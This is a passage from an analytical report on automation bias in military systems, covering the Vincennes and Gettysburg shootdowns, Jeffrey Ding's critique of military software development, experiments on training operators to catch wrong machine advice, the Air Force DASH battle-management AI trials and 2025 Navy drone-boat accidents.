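Both men supported the captain's decision. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that one officer was faulted for not adequately verifying the information he gave Rogers.

Some later accounts differ from the investigation. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. It recorded a climb and a Mode III code, which people had to interpret. The crew therefore gave the machine a wrong label rather than overruling a correct one. About seven minutes passed between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* gives four, which is roughly how long Rogers knew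 of a possible threat.

### USS *Gettysburg*

On the night of 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile reached it. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. The cruiser's crew thought the jets were anti-ship missiles launched by the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel group that had attacked the carrier's strike group that night.

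U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to too little training with the strike group, poor cohesion within it and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. This summary does not mention equipment, but the investigators described serious equipment faults.

A strike group official told investigators that the group's joint training at sea had lasted only two days, which left no time to try another method when something went wrong. On the night of the shootdown, key members of the cruiser's crew did not carry out steps that should have kept them from firing on friendly jets, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

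**Team integration.** *Gettysburg* directed air defence for the whole strike group but had operated with it on only seven of the previous 45 days. Its crew did not help plan that day's attack on the Houthis, and the carrier air wing's air defence briefing did not reach every unit. The Houthis struck back sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some jets from the attack to defence, which surprised the cruiser's captain. His crew came to believe that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared in the system as "unknown".

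The cruiser's IFF had been failing intermittently for weeks. The Link 16 data network was down for about three hours that evening but came back more than two hours before the shootdown. The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead also had problems. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF fault affected other types of ship as well.

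The sailors on duty did not know that IFF was failing, so they gave too much weight to the lack of a friendly reply. The fault was technical, but the crew's ignorance of it was a failure of procedure, because each outgoing watch could have told the next that IFF was unreliable and that a missing reply did not show an aircraft was hostile.

The strike group was also slow to stop the shooting. At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, a staff member noticed friendly tracks where the cruiser had reported an enemy missile, and somebody radioed, "Stop shooting at us." Almost five minutes passed before the battle watch captain ordered a cease-fire. The cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute, so even a prompt order might have come too late for the second jet.

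The investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. They also found that people at several other levels could have prevented it. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million on correcting faults in Aegis and has started 15 training initiatives. Because it did both at once, a fall in mistakes would not show whether the software fixes or the training caused it.

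### Did the Navy's approach work better than the Army's?

Kahn and colleagues compare Aegis with Patriot because the two systems can do much the same things but the services use them differently. Army guidance and training before 2003 encouraged crews to trust Patriot. The Navy has several qualified sailors help identify a track, even when Aegis could do it automatically, and warns them that parts of the system may fail. Both services killed people by mistake. Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation can encourage or discourage automation bias through doctrine, training and certification, but neither approach removes the risk.

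Distrust of a machine does not necessarily protect friendly aircraft. In a 1991 Navy training manual that Kahn and her colleagues quote, sailors learn that when a contact does not reply, the IFF equipment may be faulty. They should get as many friendly aircraft as possible to investigate, but if time is short, they must assume that the contact is an enemy. Under this rule, a crew could know that IFF was unreliable and still fire on a friendly jet.

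Trusting people also has a weakness, because an error can spread from one person to the next. On *Vincennes*, the adviser trusted the sailor, and Rogers trusted the adviser. The adviser had no particular objection to the computer and assumed that his shipmates had read it correctly, so Kahn and her colleagues are only partly right to treat this case as a bias against automation.

The record cannot show which service has the safer approach. Patriot crews mistakenly shot down two aircraft in 2003, and Aegis crews mistakenly shot down one in 1988 and another in 2024. If both services had the same number of chances to make such a mistake, four shootdowns would split evenly 37.5 percent of the time with equal risks, and about 21 percent of the time if one service's risk were three times the other's. An even split is therefore weak evidence that the approaches are equally safe.

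In reality, the numbers of chances were not equal. Houthi forces tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times in the 14 months before *Gettysburg* fired, according to Air Force Times. If the Navy had engaged a target each time, the cruiser's two mistaken engagements would have been about 1 percent of the total. This looks much better than the 18 percent that Hawley counted for Patriot in 2003. However, the Navy had two more decades of technology and experience, and nobody has published how many friendly aircraft flew within range of the ships.

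Comparing only accidents also leaves out the times when a crew correctly overruled a machine or a machine's output corrected a crew's error. The cases still show that two services can trust similar equipment to different degrees, and that having people make the decision is not a sufficient safeguard.

### Ding's case against the software process

Ding, a political scientist, thinks both services' accidents stemmed from how contractors developed the software years earlier. In *Machine Failing* he blames the "waterfall" method, in which developers set the requirements, then design, build, test and deliver the software in that order. Military users try it only near the end. As a result, he argues, displays can be confusing, developers miss problems that users would have spotted, and known faults remain because it is too late to fix them.

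Ding's introductory example is a Patriot battery that failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991. The software's timing became less accurate the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the system for long without restarting it. Ding argues that a better Army organisation could not have prevented the failure. But an order to restart the system at set intervals might have prevented it, if the specialists had told the crews about the fault. The developers also needed to hear from the crews.

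#### Aegis and Patriot

Ding's account of *Vincennes* draws on Matt Jaffe, who worked on Aegis in the 1970s as an engineer at its contractor, RCA, and had served on ships with earlier versions of such systems. Jaffe argued with his boss for an indicator of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. The ship's operators still had none in 1988, so during combat they had to compare altitude readings from different moments in their heads or on paper. Jaffe recalls that the Navy discussed the written requirements with RCA in one meeting of a few hours.

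This is strong evidence for Ding's argument because Jaffe had wanted the feature long before the accident, and Crowe asked for something similar after it. But the indicator might not have saved the airliner, because the adviser didn't look at the altitude on his console and might have overlooked an arrow there too. An arrow on the large shared screen would have been harder to miss.

Ding also discusses another possible explanation for the reported descent, which is that Aegis changed the airliner's track number and gave the old number to an American jet landing on a distant carrier. Anyone who asked for the altitude of the old track number would then have received the descending jet's altitude. If so, stress mattered less than Crist believed, and the remedy was an alert whenever a track number changed. But a rule requiring crews to confirm a track's position as well as its number before firing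 would also have exposed the mix-up.

Ding quotes Scharre's finding that testers had already seen Patriot mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody corrected the fault, which supports Ding's argument, but nobody included it in the operators' training either, which was an organisational failure. Ding doubts that more experienced crews could have done much, because they had so little time and information.

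#### The *McCain* and Kabul

Ding's other accident was a collision on 21 August 2017, when the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* turned and hit an oil tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. The captain had switched the steering system to a backup mode that let sailors at different stations take control, and the crew became confused about which station controlled which propeller. The system's developers had replaced physical throttles with touch screens, and nobody had consulted the Navy's own specialists in designing such controls. In a later Navy survey, crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

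Investigators also found that the sailors on the bridge were exhausted and that the crew lacked training on the system. Ding argues that the system's manuals were so poor that even a very good crew would have struggled. The captain had come to rely on the backup mode partly because he did not understand some of the automatic functions. This departure from procedure removed built-in safeguards. Ding uses the case to challenge high-reliability researchers, who often praise experienced operators for departing from procedure when safety requires it.

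For contrast, Ding describes software that the Air Force developed in short cycles with constant advice from users. Kessel Run, the Air Force's software unit, made a tool that scheduled flights during the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. The surge in flights caused the tool to fail intermittently, and engineers made several fixes within 12 hours while talking to its users. The military directed 2,627 flights during the operation. Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission and that mistakes would have had different consequences than in his other cases. The tool did not have to distinguish friends from enemies, and nobody knows how many accidents an older tool would have caused.

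#### What remains for doctrine and training

Ding's four cases are a good argument for involving users early, but they do not show how much doing so would reduce accidents. The waterfall method was typical of military software, so it also produced systems that had no such accidents. *Vincennes* had patrolled the Gulf region for more than a month with the same Aegis design before it shot down an airliner. Defenders of organisational remedies can therefore argue that bad software made the mistake possible, but that the crew's expectations, training and rules help explain why it happened that day.

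The *Gettysburg* case partly supports each side. The Navy discovered a widespread software fault during combat and then paid to fix it, which fits Ding's view. But other ships had the fault too, so it does not fully explain why *Gettysburg* fired. The poor planning and the failure to warn the watch explain that better. Ding complains that accident investigators concentrate on operators and neglect designers, and the Navy's public summary of this case does leave out the equipment.

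Ding does not deny that human error played a part. In his view, doctrine and training still have to protect people from faults that developers have not yet fixed, and fixes can take years. Doctrine and training also affect what developers learn, because a crew that practises hard cases and reports every failure can give engineers much better advice than one that quietly works around the faults.

In Aegis doctrine statements, crews can set the speed or distance at which a rule takes effect, but developers decide which conditions a rule can test. A captain can have the computer warn him before he fires on a climbing aircraft only if the software allows a change in altitude as a condition. Otherwise he has to order someone to read the altitude twice to see whether it has changed.

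## Experiments on training and reliance on machine advice

In an experiment, researchers can give many people the same task and the same wrong advice, then count how many follow it. Accident investigators cannot repeat an event with a better-trained crew to see whether the outcome changes. Most of the relevant experiments measure automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine, and a few also test whether training reduces it.

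### West Point cadets and civilians

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians from nine countries. All the civilians were 25 or younger and had attended university, so they resembled the cadets in age and education.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each one belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most of these ten, they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

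The main result comes from the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 percent), and civilians did so in 143 of 1,592 (9 percent). Because many of those rounds involved correct advice, which could not cause this mistake, the researchers also looked only at rounds with wrong advice. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, they estimated that cadets followed wrong advice about 8 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and civilians about 18 percent (15.0 to 21.3). Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gap.

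Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in AI was better calibrated, meaning closer to what the advice deserved. This requires cadets to accept good advice as well as reject bad advice, and the evidence on good advice is much weaker. The researchers report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 percent, which they call algorithm aversion. But these figures probably include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, and a participant who then kept that answer did not reject the advice. Each person played five easier rounds and had a four in nine chance of AI advice in each, so 702 civilians would have received it about 1,560 times. The researchers counted 1,592 rounds, which suggests that they excluded few or none.

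The cadets also paid more attention than civilians to what the researchers told them about the adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when told that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" and in 4.6 percent when told that it was still being tested. Civilians made almost no distinction. The tested adviser was no more accurate than the untested one in this experiment, so trusting the description did not help the cadets, although it is sensible to give more weight to a tested adviser. Real crews could be misled in the same way if, as happened with Patriot, testers noticed a fault and nobody corrected it.

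### Did training make the difference?

The two groups differed in many ways besides military training.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the experiment | 2025 | 2022 |
| Men | 72% | 43% |
| Education in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 59% | 36% |
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Average score for knowledge and experience of AI (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.25 |

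Kahn and colleagues think training probably helped but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. West Point selects its cadets from people who want to be officers, rather than at random, so the cadets may have been more careful than the civilians before their training began. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets whom the course director invited took part, and the volunteers may have been more interested in the subject than the rest.

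The three years between the experiments also matter. The researchers argue that the gap makes little difference because recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, but willingness to believe an AI may well depend on the year. By 2025 many students had used chatbots and seen them give confident wrong answers. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is generally more accurate than humans, while more civilians agreed than disagreed. The cadets may have learned this caution at West Point or from using chatbots themselves.

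Skill at the task could also explain the gap between the groups, since people who can identify an aircraft themselves have less reason to accept someone else's answer. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores. But the practice rounds had no time limit, so the scores are only a rough measure of how well a person identifies aircraft in seven seconds.

After the researchers accounted for whether someone was a cadet, a higher score for knowledge and experience of AI did not predict fewer mistakes, which is evidence against the idea that lessons about AI explain the difference. General military training, motivation or selection could explain it instead, but cadets made only 20 such mistakes, so the analysis could easily have missed a modest effect of AI knowledge. A better test would give an AI course to a random half of a West Point class and then show both halves the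 same wrong advice. The researchers want to repeat the experiment with sergeants, older officers and other services, which would show how widely the result applies but would not separate the effect of training from that of selection.

### A little knowledge of AI

The civilians came from an earlier survey experiment by two of the same researchers. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) gave the aircraft task to about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. It also scored each person's background in AI from quiz answers, familiarity with the subject and experience of using or programming software.

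Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the lowest scores for AI background changed their answers after AI advice 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. They attribute this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their account, complete beginners distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and those with more knowledge have learned its limits.

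Half the advice was correct, however, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. People with a strong background in AI may have changed their answers less often because they judged the advice better or because they were stubborn. A separate analysis supports the first explanation. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected an error, rather than introduced one, rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased. The upper end of the curve is uncertain, because three quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 out of 1 and only 25 people got both quiz questions fully right.

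If the curve is correct, a short course could do harm by moving some people from distrust to overconfidence. The AI curriculum that Trump ordered for national security staff might have this effect if it taught only the basics. But the rise from 20 to 25 percent is modest, and nobody in the experiment took a course. People with different backgrounds in AI may also differ in age, job or temperament, which could explain some of the rise.

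Skill at recognising aircraft mattered about as much as knowledge of AI. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got every round right. An operator who can identify aircraft without help may therefore need less instruction about the machine's weaknesses.

### Telling people that the machine can fail

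The simplest training is a warning. In *Automation*, an old report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment run on a 486 computer in which 80 students flew simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched a map and four gauges. Half also had an automated aid that alerted them to events and told them what to do. Skitka's team warned these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges were always right.

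In six of the 100 events, the aid gave no alert. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six events, while students without it missed 0.18. In another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these six instructions, or about 65 percent, and only one student followed none.

The students estimated that the aid was right about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent. They underrated it and still followed it without checking, perhaps because the joystick task demanded most of their attention. A warning can therefore change what operators believe about a machine while they keep looking in the same places.

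Overall, students who had the aid did better, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Removing the aid from such a task would prevent some mistakes but cause a larger number of others. That would be a bad choice for monitoring a gauge, but it might be a good one for firing a gun, because one wrong shot can do far more harm than several late responses.

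Skitka warned every student who had the aid. Her experiment therefore shows that a warning is not enough, but measuring whether it helped would have required a group that had the aid and received no warning.

### Practising with failures

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compares warning people that an automated aid may fail with also exposing them to its failures in training. The researchers trained 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and suggested repairs. The researchers told all the students that the aid might fail and that they should check the system themselves. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter gave feedback to make sure they noticed.

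In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly nine times and then missed a fault. Eighty percent of the students who had only heard a warning overlooked the fault, compared with 18 percent of those who had practised with missed alarms. The groups had about a dozen students each, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the difference was too large to put down to chance. The warned students learned from this failure, and when the aid missed another fault later in the test, the two groups did about equally well.

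The aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74 percent of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. Students who had practiced with missed alarms had learned to watch for silent faults but not to question the aid's diagnoses. In earlier work, the Berlin researchers had found that practice with wrong diagnoses made students check diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them watch the system more closely when no alarm sounded. Trainers therefore need to plant every kind of failure they want a crew to catch. For the gun at the air base, that would mean exercises in which the software misses a drone, labels a friendly aircraft as hostile, or shows a correctly identified aircraft in the wrong place.

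A larger experiment found that people can also learn to question wrong diagnoses. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) randomly assigned 88 students to groups using the same life-support simulation. For half of the students, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the main session. After 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, it gave every student a wrong one. Of the 44 students who had seen the early failure, 2 (4.5 percent) followed the wrong advice, compared with 9 (20.4 percent) of the 44 who had not.

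Among students who went through the longer session, those who had seen the early failure checked 97 percent of the information needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92 percent for the others. They kept checking even as their trust in the aid slowly recovered with each correct diagnosis, and they did not take significantly longer. That is encouraging for a crew with little time, although the result depends on only 11 students who followed the wrong advice.

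#### Looking without seeing

Manzey and colleagues also investigated why those 11 students went wrong. Six had not checked all the necessary information. The other five had opened every reading they needed, and the readings contradicted the aid. Yet four of them could not correctly report what they had just seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was actually much lower. Only one student knew about the contradiction and followed the aid anyway.

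This is a problem for any procedure that requires a crew to look at a second source. An officer may open the flight list, glance at it and approve the shot without noticing that a friendly helicopter is due. A record of the screens opened would still show that the check had taken place. A better procedure might require the officer to read the track's height and speed aloud before seeing the software's label, because it is harder to report a number without noticing it. The Berlin experiments did not test this procedure.

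#### Can training prevent the bias?

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the earlier research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, can influence teams, and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Manzey's own later experiment is compatible with this, because seeing a failure made the mistake less common, but two of the students who had seen one still followed the wrong diagnosis. The review therefore refutes the idea that training makes a crew immune, but leaves open whether training with failures is worthwhile.

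### Making people answer for their checks

Armed forces already hold operators responsible for their decisions, so it matters whether accountability makes people check more carefully. Whether it does depends on how the experimenters create accountability. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students the experimenters had made accountable.

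Results from professionals are less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits on airline-style flight scenarios. Telling some pilots that they were accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable did better, but this may be because careful people both feel more responsible and check more often. If so, ordering people to feel responsible would achieve little. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, also linked the benefit to people who felt accountable.

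These are old studies, but newer work on civilian tasks raises a similar concern. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring experiment in which it helped to show users ratings on several separate factors instead of one combined score, but not to tell them that they were responsible for the final decision. For the base, this suggests that a screen showing a track's speed, height and IFF reply may help more than reminding the officer that he or she is responsible for the decision to fire.

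Accountability can also make checking slower, which may discourage people from doing it. In *Bias in the Loop*, participants reviewed suggestions from an AI, and some had to type in the correct value whenever they reported an error. This group made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. Similarly, an operator has an incentive to agree with the software if he can accept its label with one click but must write a justification each time he rejects it. The same experiment found that people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, and that attitude towards AI predicted performance better than age or other demographic characteristics.

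Practice with failures has the best evidence of the three approaches. The Berlin researchers compared groups that had experienced a failure with groups that had not, and measured their mistakes rather than their opinions. Accountability has helped in some experiments and not in others, and warnings alone left most people unprepared for the first failure. The approaches can be combined, since a warning takes little effort and a crew needs some explanation of the failures it practises with.

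### The Navy's training for teams

After the *Vincennes* shootdown, the US Navy's research programme Tactical Decision Making Under Stress studied how whole teams in a ship's combat centre handle uncertain information. In one of its experiments, Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty taught teams to recognise signs of rising stress and to pass on useful information before anyone asked for it. The trained teams performed better in simulated missions than they had before, and better than a control group.

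This is stronger evidence about training than the West Point comparison, because the researchers changed the training and measured the effect. But they measured how well the teams worked together, not how often anybody accepted a wrong label from a machine. Sharing information quickly helps when a sailor has the correct altitude and the captain does not, but it also spreads the error faster when the sailor has misread the altitude, as on *Vincennes*, so a team also needs to practise asking where a report came from.

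### From the laboratory to a real crew

The error rates in these experiments cannot be applied directly to a weapon. Across the Berlin studies, the share of students who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from 4.5 to 74 percent, although every study used a version of the same simulation. Small changes in the task, the training or the time available can evidently change the error rate greatly. The experiments are more useful for comparing two ways of training than for predicting how often a gun crew will make a mistake.

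The participants also faced almost no consequences for a wrong answer. West Point cadets received a few bonus points for completing the roughly 12-minute survey, whether or not they identified the aircraft correctly. Fear and fatigue could make a crew check less, though the risk of killing friendly forces could make it check more. Because the cadets had to answer in every round, they could not overlook an aircraft that the software had not flagged.

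The adviser in the aircraft task was also unrealistically poor. It was wrong half the time, and armed forces would normally reject such a system. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these mistakes with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. If so, cadets who did well with a poor adviser might be less alert after months with a good one. The longest session in the 2012 Berlin experiment gave students about two hours with the aid, which was too short to show whether the benefit of an early failure lasts until a crew's next exercise.

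Professionals also make these mistakes. In an experiment that Manzey and colleagues recount, pilots responded to ice on a simulated aircraft. Accurate advice improved their decisions, but inaccurate advice led to worse decisions than no advice, particularly when the aid recommended an action instead of only identifying the problem. BrainFacts describes 40 clinicians whose accuracy in reading knee scans rose from 87 to 96 percent with AI, but almost half of their remaining mistakes came from automation bias.

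There is less evidence about military professionals. Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but the participants were cadets, not officers. Kahn and colleagues also cite surveys in which Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow asked American cadets and officers about their attitudes to AI. Some respondents trusted it in theory but wanted careful limits on its use. Skitka's students doubted their aid but followed it anyway, so asking people about their attitudes is a poor substitute for observing what they do.

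Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that armed forces may be better placed than companies to manage over-reliance because they control their members' training and procedures. This is plausible, since an army can order a crew to practise with failures every month, while a software company cannot require this of its customers. The essay offers no data but gives a useful example of training that encourages reliance. Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer is better at setting the aircraft's angle, and a pilot who intervenes makes a crash more likely. Training pilots only to distrust automation would be dangerous in this situation.

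An experiment with real crews would need many operators. Suppose that 20 percent of operators follow a wrong label after ordinary training, and that only 10 percent do so after practice with failures. Researchers would need about 200 operators in each group, each facing one planted error, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Testing each operator several times would reduce the number, but the later tests would be less realistic because missing one error can make people more alert to the next, as most of the students in Berlin caught the second silent fault after missing the first.

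## Exercises, trials and test accidents

Military exercises supply much of what laboratory experiments lack. Trained units use their own equipment, often for days at a time, and another unit can play an enemy who looks for weak points. A US Navy drone-boat unit went to Poland to play the enemy in the 2026 BALTOPS exercise, so that allied navies could practise stopping a drone-boat attack, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026). If the defenders always watched the same channel, the attackers could notice and take another route.

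In July the same unit drove a boat with a live warhead into a decommissioned warship in the Pacific. The boat worked as designed, but the strike showed little about how to defend a ship, because the target could not manoeuvre or shoot back.

The main weakness of exercises is that units can repeat them only a few times. In fiscal year 2024 the Army held four Warfighter exercises, which are simulated campaigns for large headquarters. Twenty clean rehearsals by the air base's gun crew cannot rule out an error rate of 10 percent, and 300 clean trials cannot rule out one of 1 percent. Exercises also seldom have a control group. If every unit uses the new procedure, nobody can tell how well the same units would have done with the old one.

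### The DASH trials

The US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) test AI tools for battle management, the job of directing aircraft and other forces during combat, and include a comparison. After the first trial in Las Vegas in April 2025, Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the team in charge, said that machine support could make decisions both faster and better (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*).

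In DASH 2, held that summer, crews had to choose the best available weapon for each target. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes how six companies and one military team watched crews do this without help, then built software for it in two weeks. In the final demonstrations, crews with the software competed against crews without it. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, who took part, gave some of the results in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

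In DASH 3, later in 2025, seven teams built tools that planned whole courses of action, such as a bomber's route together with its refuelling and the jamming of enemy radars. American, Canadian and British operators took part. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley) reports the results.

| | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match weapons to targets | Plan courses of action |
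| Time without software | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Time for the software | About 8 seconds | Under 1 minute |
| Usable plans without software | No figure given | 48% |
| Usable plans from the software | "On par" with people | 97% for the best tools |

The gain in speed is too large to doubt, but the gain in quality is less certain. In DASH 3 the Air Force compared its best tools with typical human performance. If seven equally good tools each produced usable plans 85 percent of the time, and judges scored 30 plans from each, the highest of the seven scores would average about 93 percent by luck alone. Henley does not report the number of plans, the average for all the tools or how judges decided whether a plan was usable. If the judges gave credit for complete calculations of fuel and timing, software built to make those calculations would have had an advantage.

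Weather is another gap. Claude said that some plans in DASH 2 were not viable, and gave the example of software that chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. DASH 3 was a limited test of whether developers had fixed this sort of mistake, because its simulation could not fully include weather and the organisers had to announce effects such as closed airfields manually. The 97 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about plans for cloudy conditions.

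Colonel John Ohlund, who led the team by then, said his staff saw no "hallucinations" in DASH 3. Henley defines the term broadly, as incorrect or irrelevant AI output. Even with the best tools, 3 percent of the plans were unusable, and some of the unusable plans might count as hallucinations by that definition.

#### Who checks 300 plans?

The Air Force says people will still make the final decision, but the published speeds leave out the time this takes. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to review the solutions to one problem, about three times as long as a crew needed to do the work unaided.

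A crew therefore needs a procedure for choosing which plans to examine. The software might pass on only its three highest-ranked plans, and an officer could check each for weather, fuel and friendly forces nearby. Claude mentions ten machine plans against three from people, which is a more manageable number. But the ranking then becomes one of the most important parts of the software, because a good plan in fourth place never reaches the officer.

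The published results do not include the number of bad plans that operators approved, which would be the most useful figure for preventing mistakes. They do describe growing trust in the software. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an operator in DASH 3, was sceptical at first but came to see its output as a good starting point, though she rated some of it as only about 80 percent of a solution. Her trust may have been deserved, but the Berlin experiments suggest that operators who come to rely on a good aid can miss its occasional errors. The organisers could measure this by mixing in unusable plans and counting how many of those the crews approve.

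#### Who did the measuring?

In DASH 2, the 711th Human Performance Wing, part of the Air Force Research Laboratory, collected data on performance, workload and teamwork. The wing has the expertise to do this well, but the laboratory helps run the trials, and the team that sponsors them announces the results. Nobody outside the Air Force has confirmed the figures. The team's leader, Cannon, was more careful than most of the press releases, saying after one experiment that the initial results exceeded human ability but that the data did not yet allow "any final assertions", according to DVIDS, the American military's media service.

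Later trials became more complicated. In May 2026 the Air Force linked three AI tools from different makers (DefenseScoop, *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). One tool identified objects, another matched them with weapons or other capabilities, and the last produced courses of action. Captain Adam Sochia said his team could complete five or six taskings in the time one used to take, but this was his impression, and the Air Force was still analysing the data.

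Linking tools also lets errors accumulate. If each of the three tools were right 95 percent of the time and an error in any one spoiled the plan, only about 86 percent of plans would be sound (0.95<sup>3</sup>). An officer who sees only the finished plan may struggle to tell that the error began when the first tool mistook a fishing boat for a warship.

ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes the latest DASH trial, in which a Space Force member led a crew that included Air Force battle managers. The laboratory's lead for the trial said that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's attention. This could reduce mistakes if operators use that attention to check the software, and a future trial could measure whether they do.

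### The Navy's drone-boat accidents

Combat in the DASH trials was simulated, so a bad plan harmed nobody. The US Navy tested real boats on the water in 2025, and its tests went wrong at least three times.

In May the Navy tried to launch about 30 drone boats that ran Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. The boats rejected their inputs and idled, which endangered other vessels in the exercise, and crews spent the night towing the drone boats in. The Wall Street Journal's account, excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, quotes a follow-up report in which four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force" unless somebody immediately corrected and vetted the software's configuration. The sailors also accused Anduril's representatives of misguiding the military. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

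Idling is a sensible response when something goes wrong with one boat, but 30 idle boats are an obstacle. A launch procedure could have limited the trouble by sending out three boats first and releasing the rest only after all three had responded correctly to a test command. If they had failed, the crews would have had only three boats to tow. The excerpt does not mention such a step, so it is unclear whether the Navy had no rule requiring it or had one that failed.

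On 23 June a support boat was towing a drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the drone boat's engine started. The drone boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. Rescuers pulled the captain from the water, and he declined medical attention. In a statement to DefenseScoop (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*), a Navy command blamed an "inadvertent command" but did not answer when asked whether the error was human or technical.

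Physically disconnecting a boat's engine before towing it may be the right remedy whether the cause was a sailor's slip or a software fault, since neither could then start the engine. Factories and repair shops likewise cut the power to a machine before anyone works on it. The Navy command halted the activity for a safety review and said it was adding safety procedures, which suggests it found the existing ones inadequate.

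In July, a drone boat stalled during another test off California. According to Reuters, a second boat hit it while officials were trying to fix a software fault. The boats came from rival makers, Saronic and BlackSea. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the second boat approaching at high speed and riding up after it hit a wave.

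The missing or ignored step here was probably an order to stop every nearby boat as soon as one stalled. The officials had noticed the stall and were working on it, so someone could have given that order if the second boat could still receive it. The harbour playbook's stop entry covers only firing, so the playbook would need a similar entry for movement.

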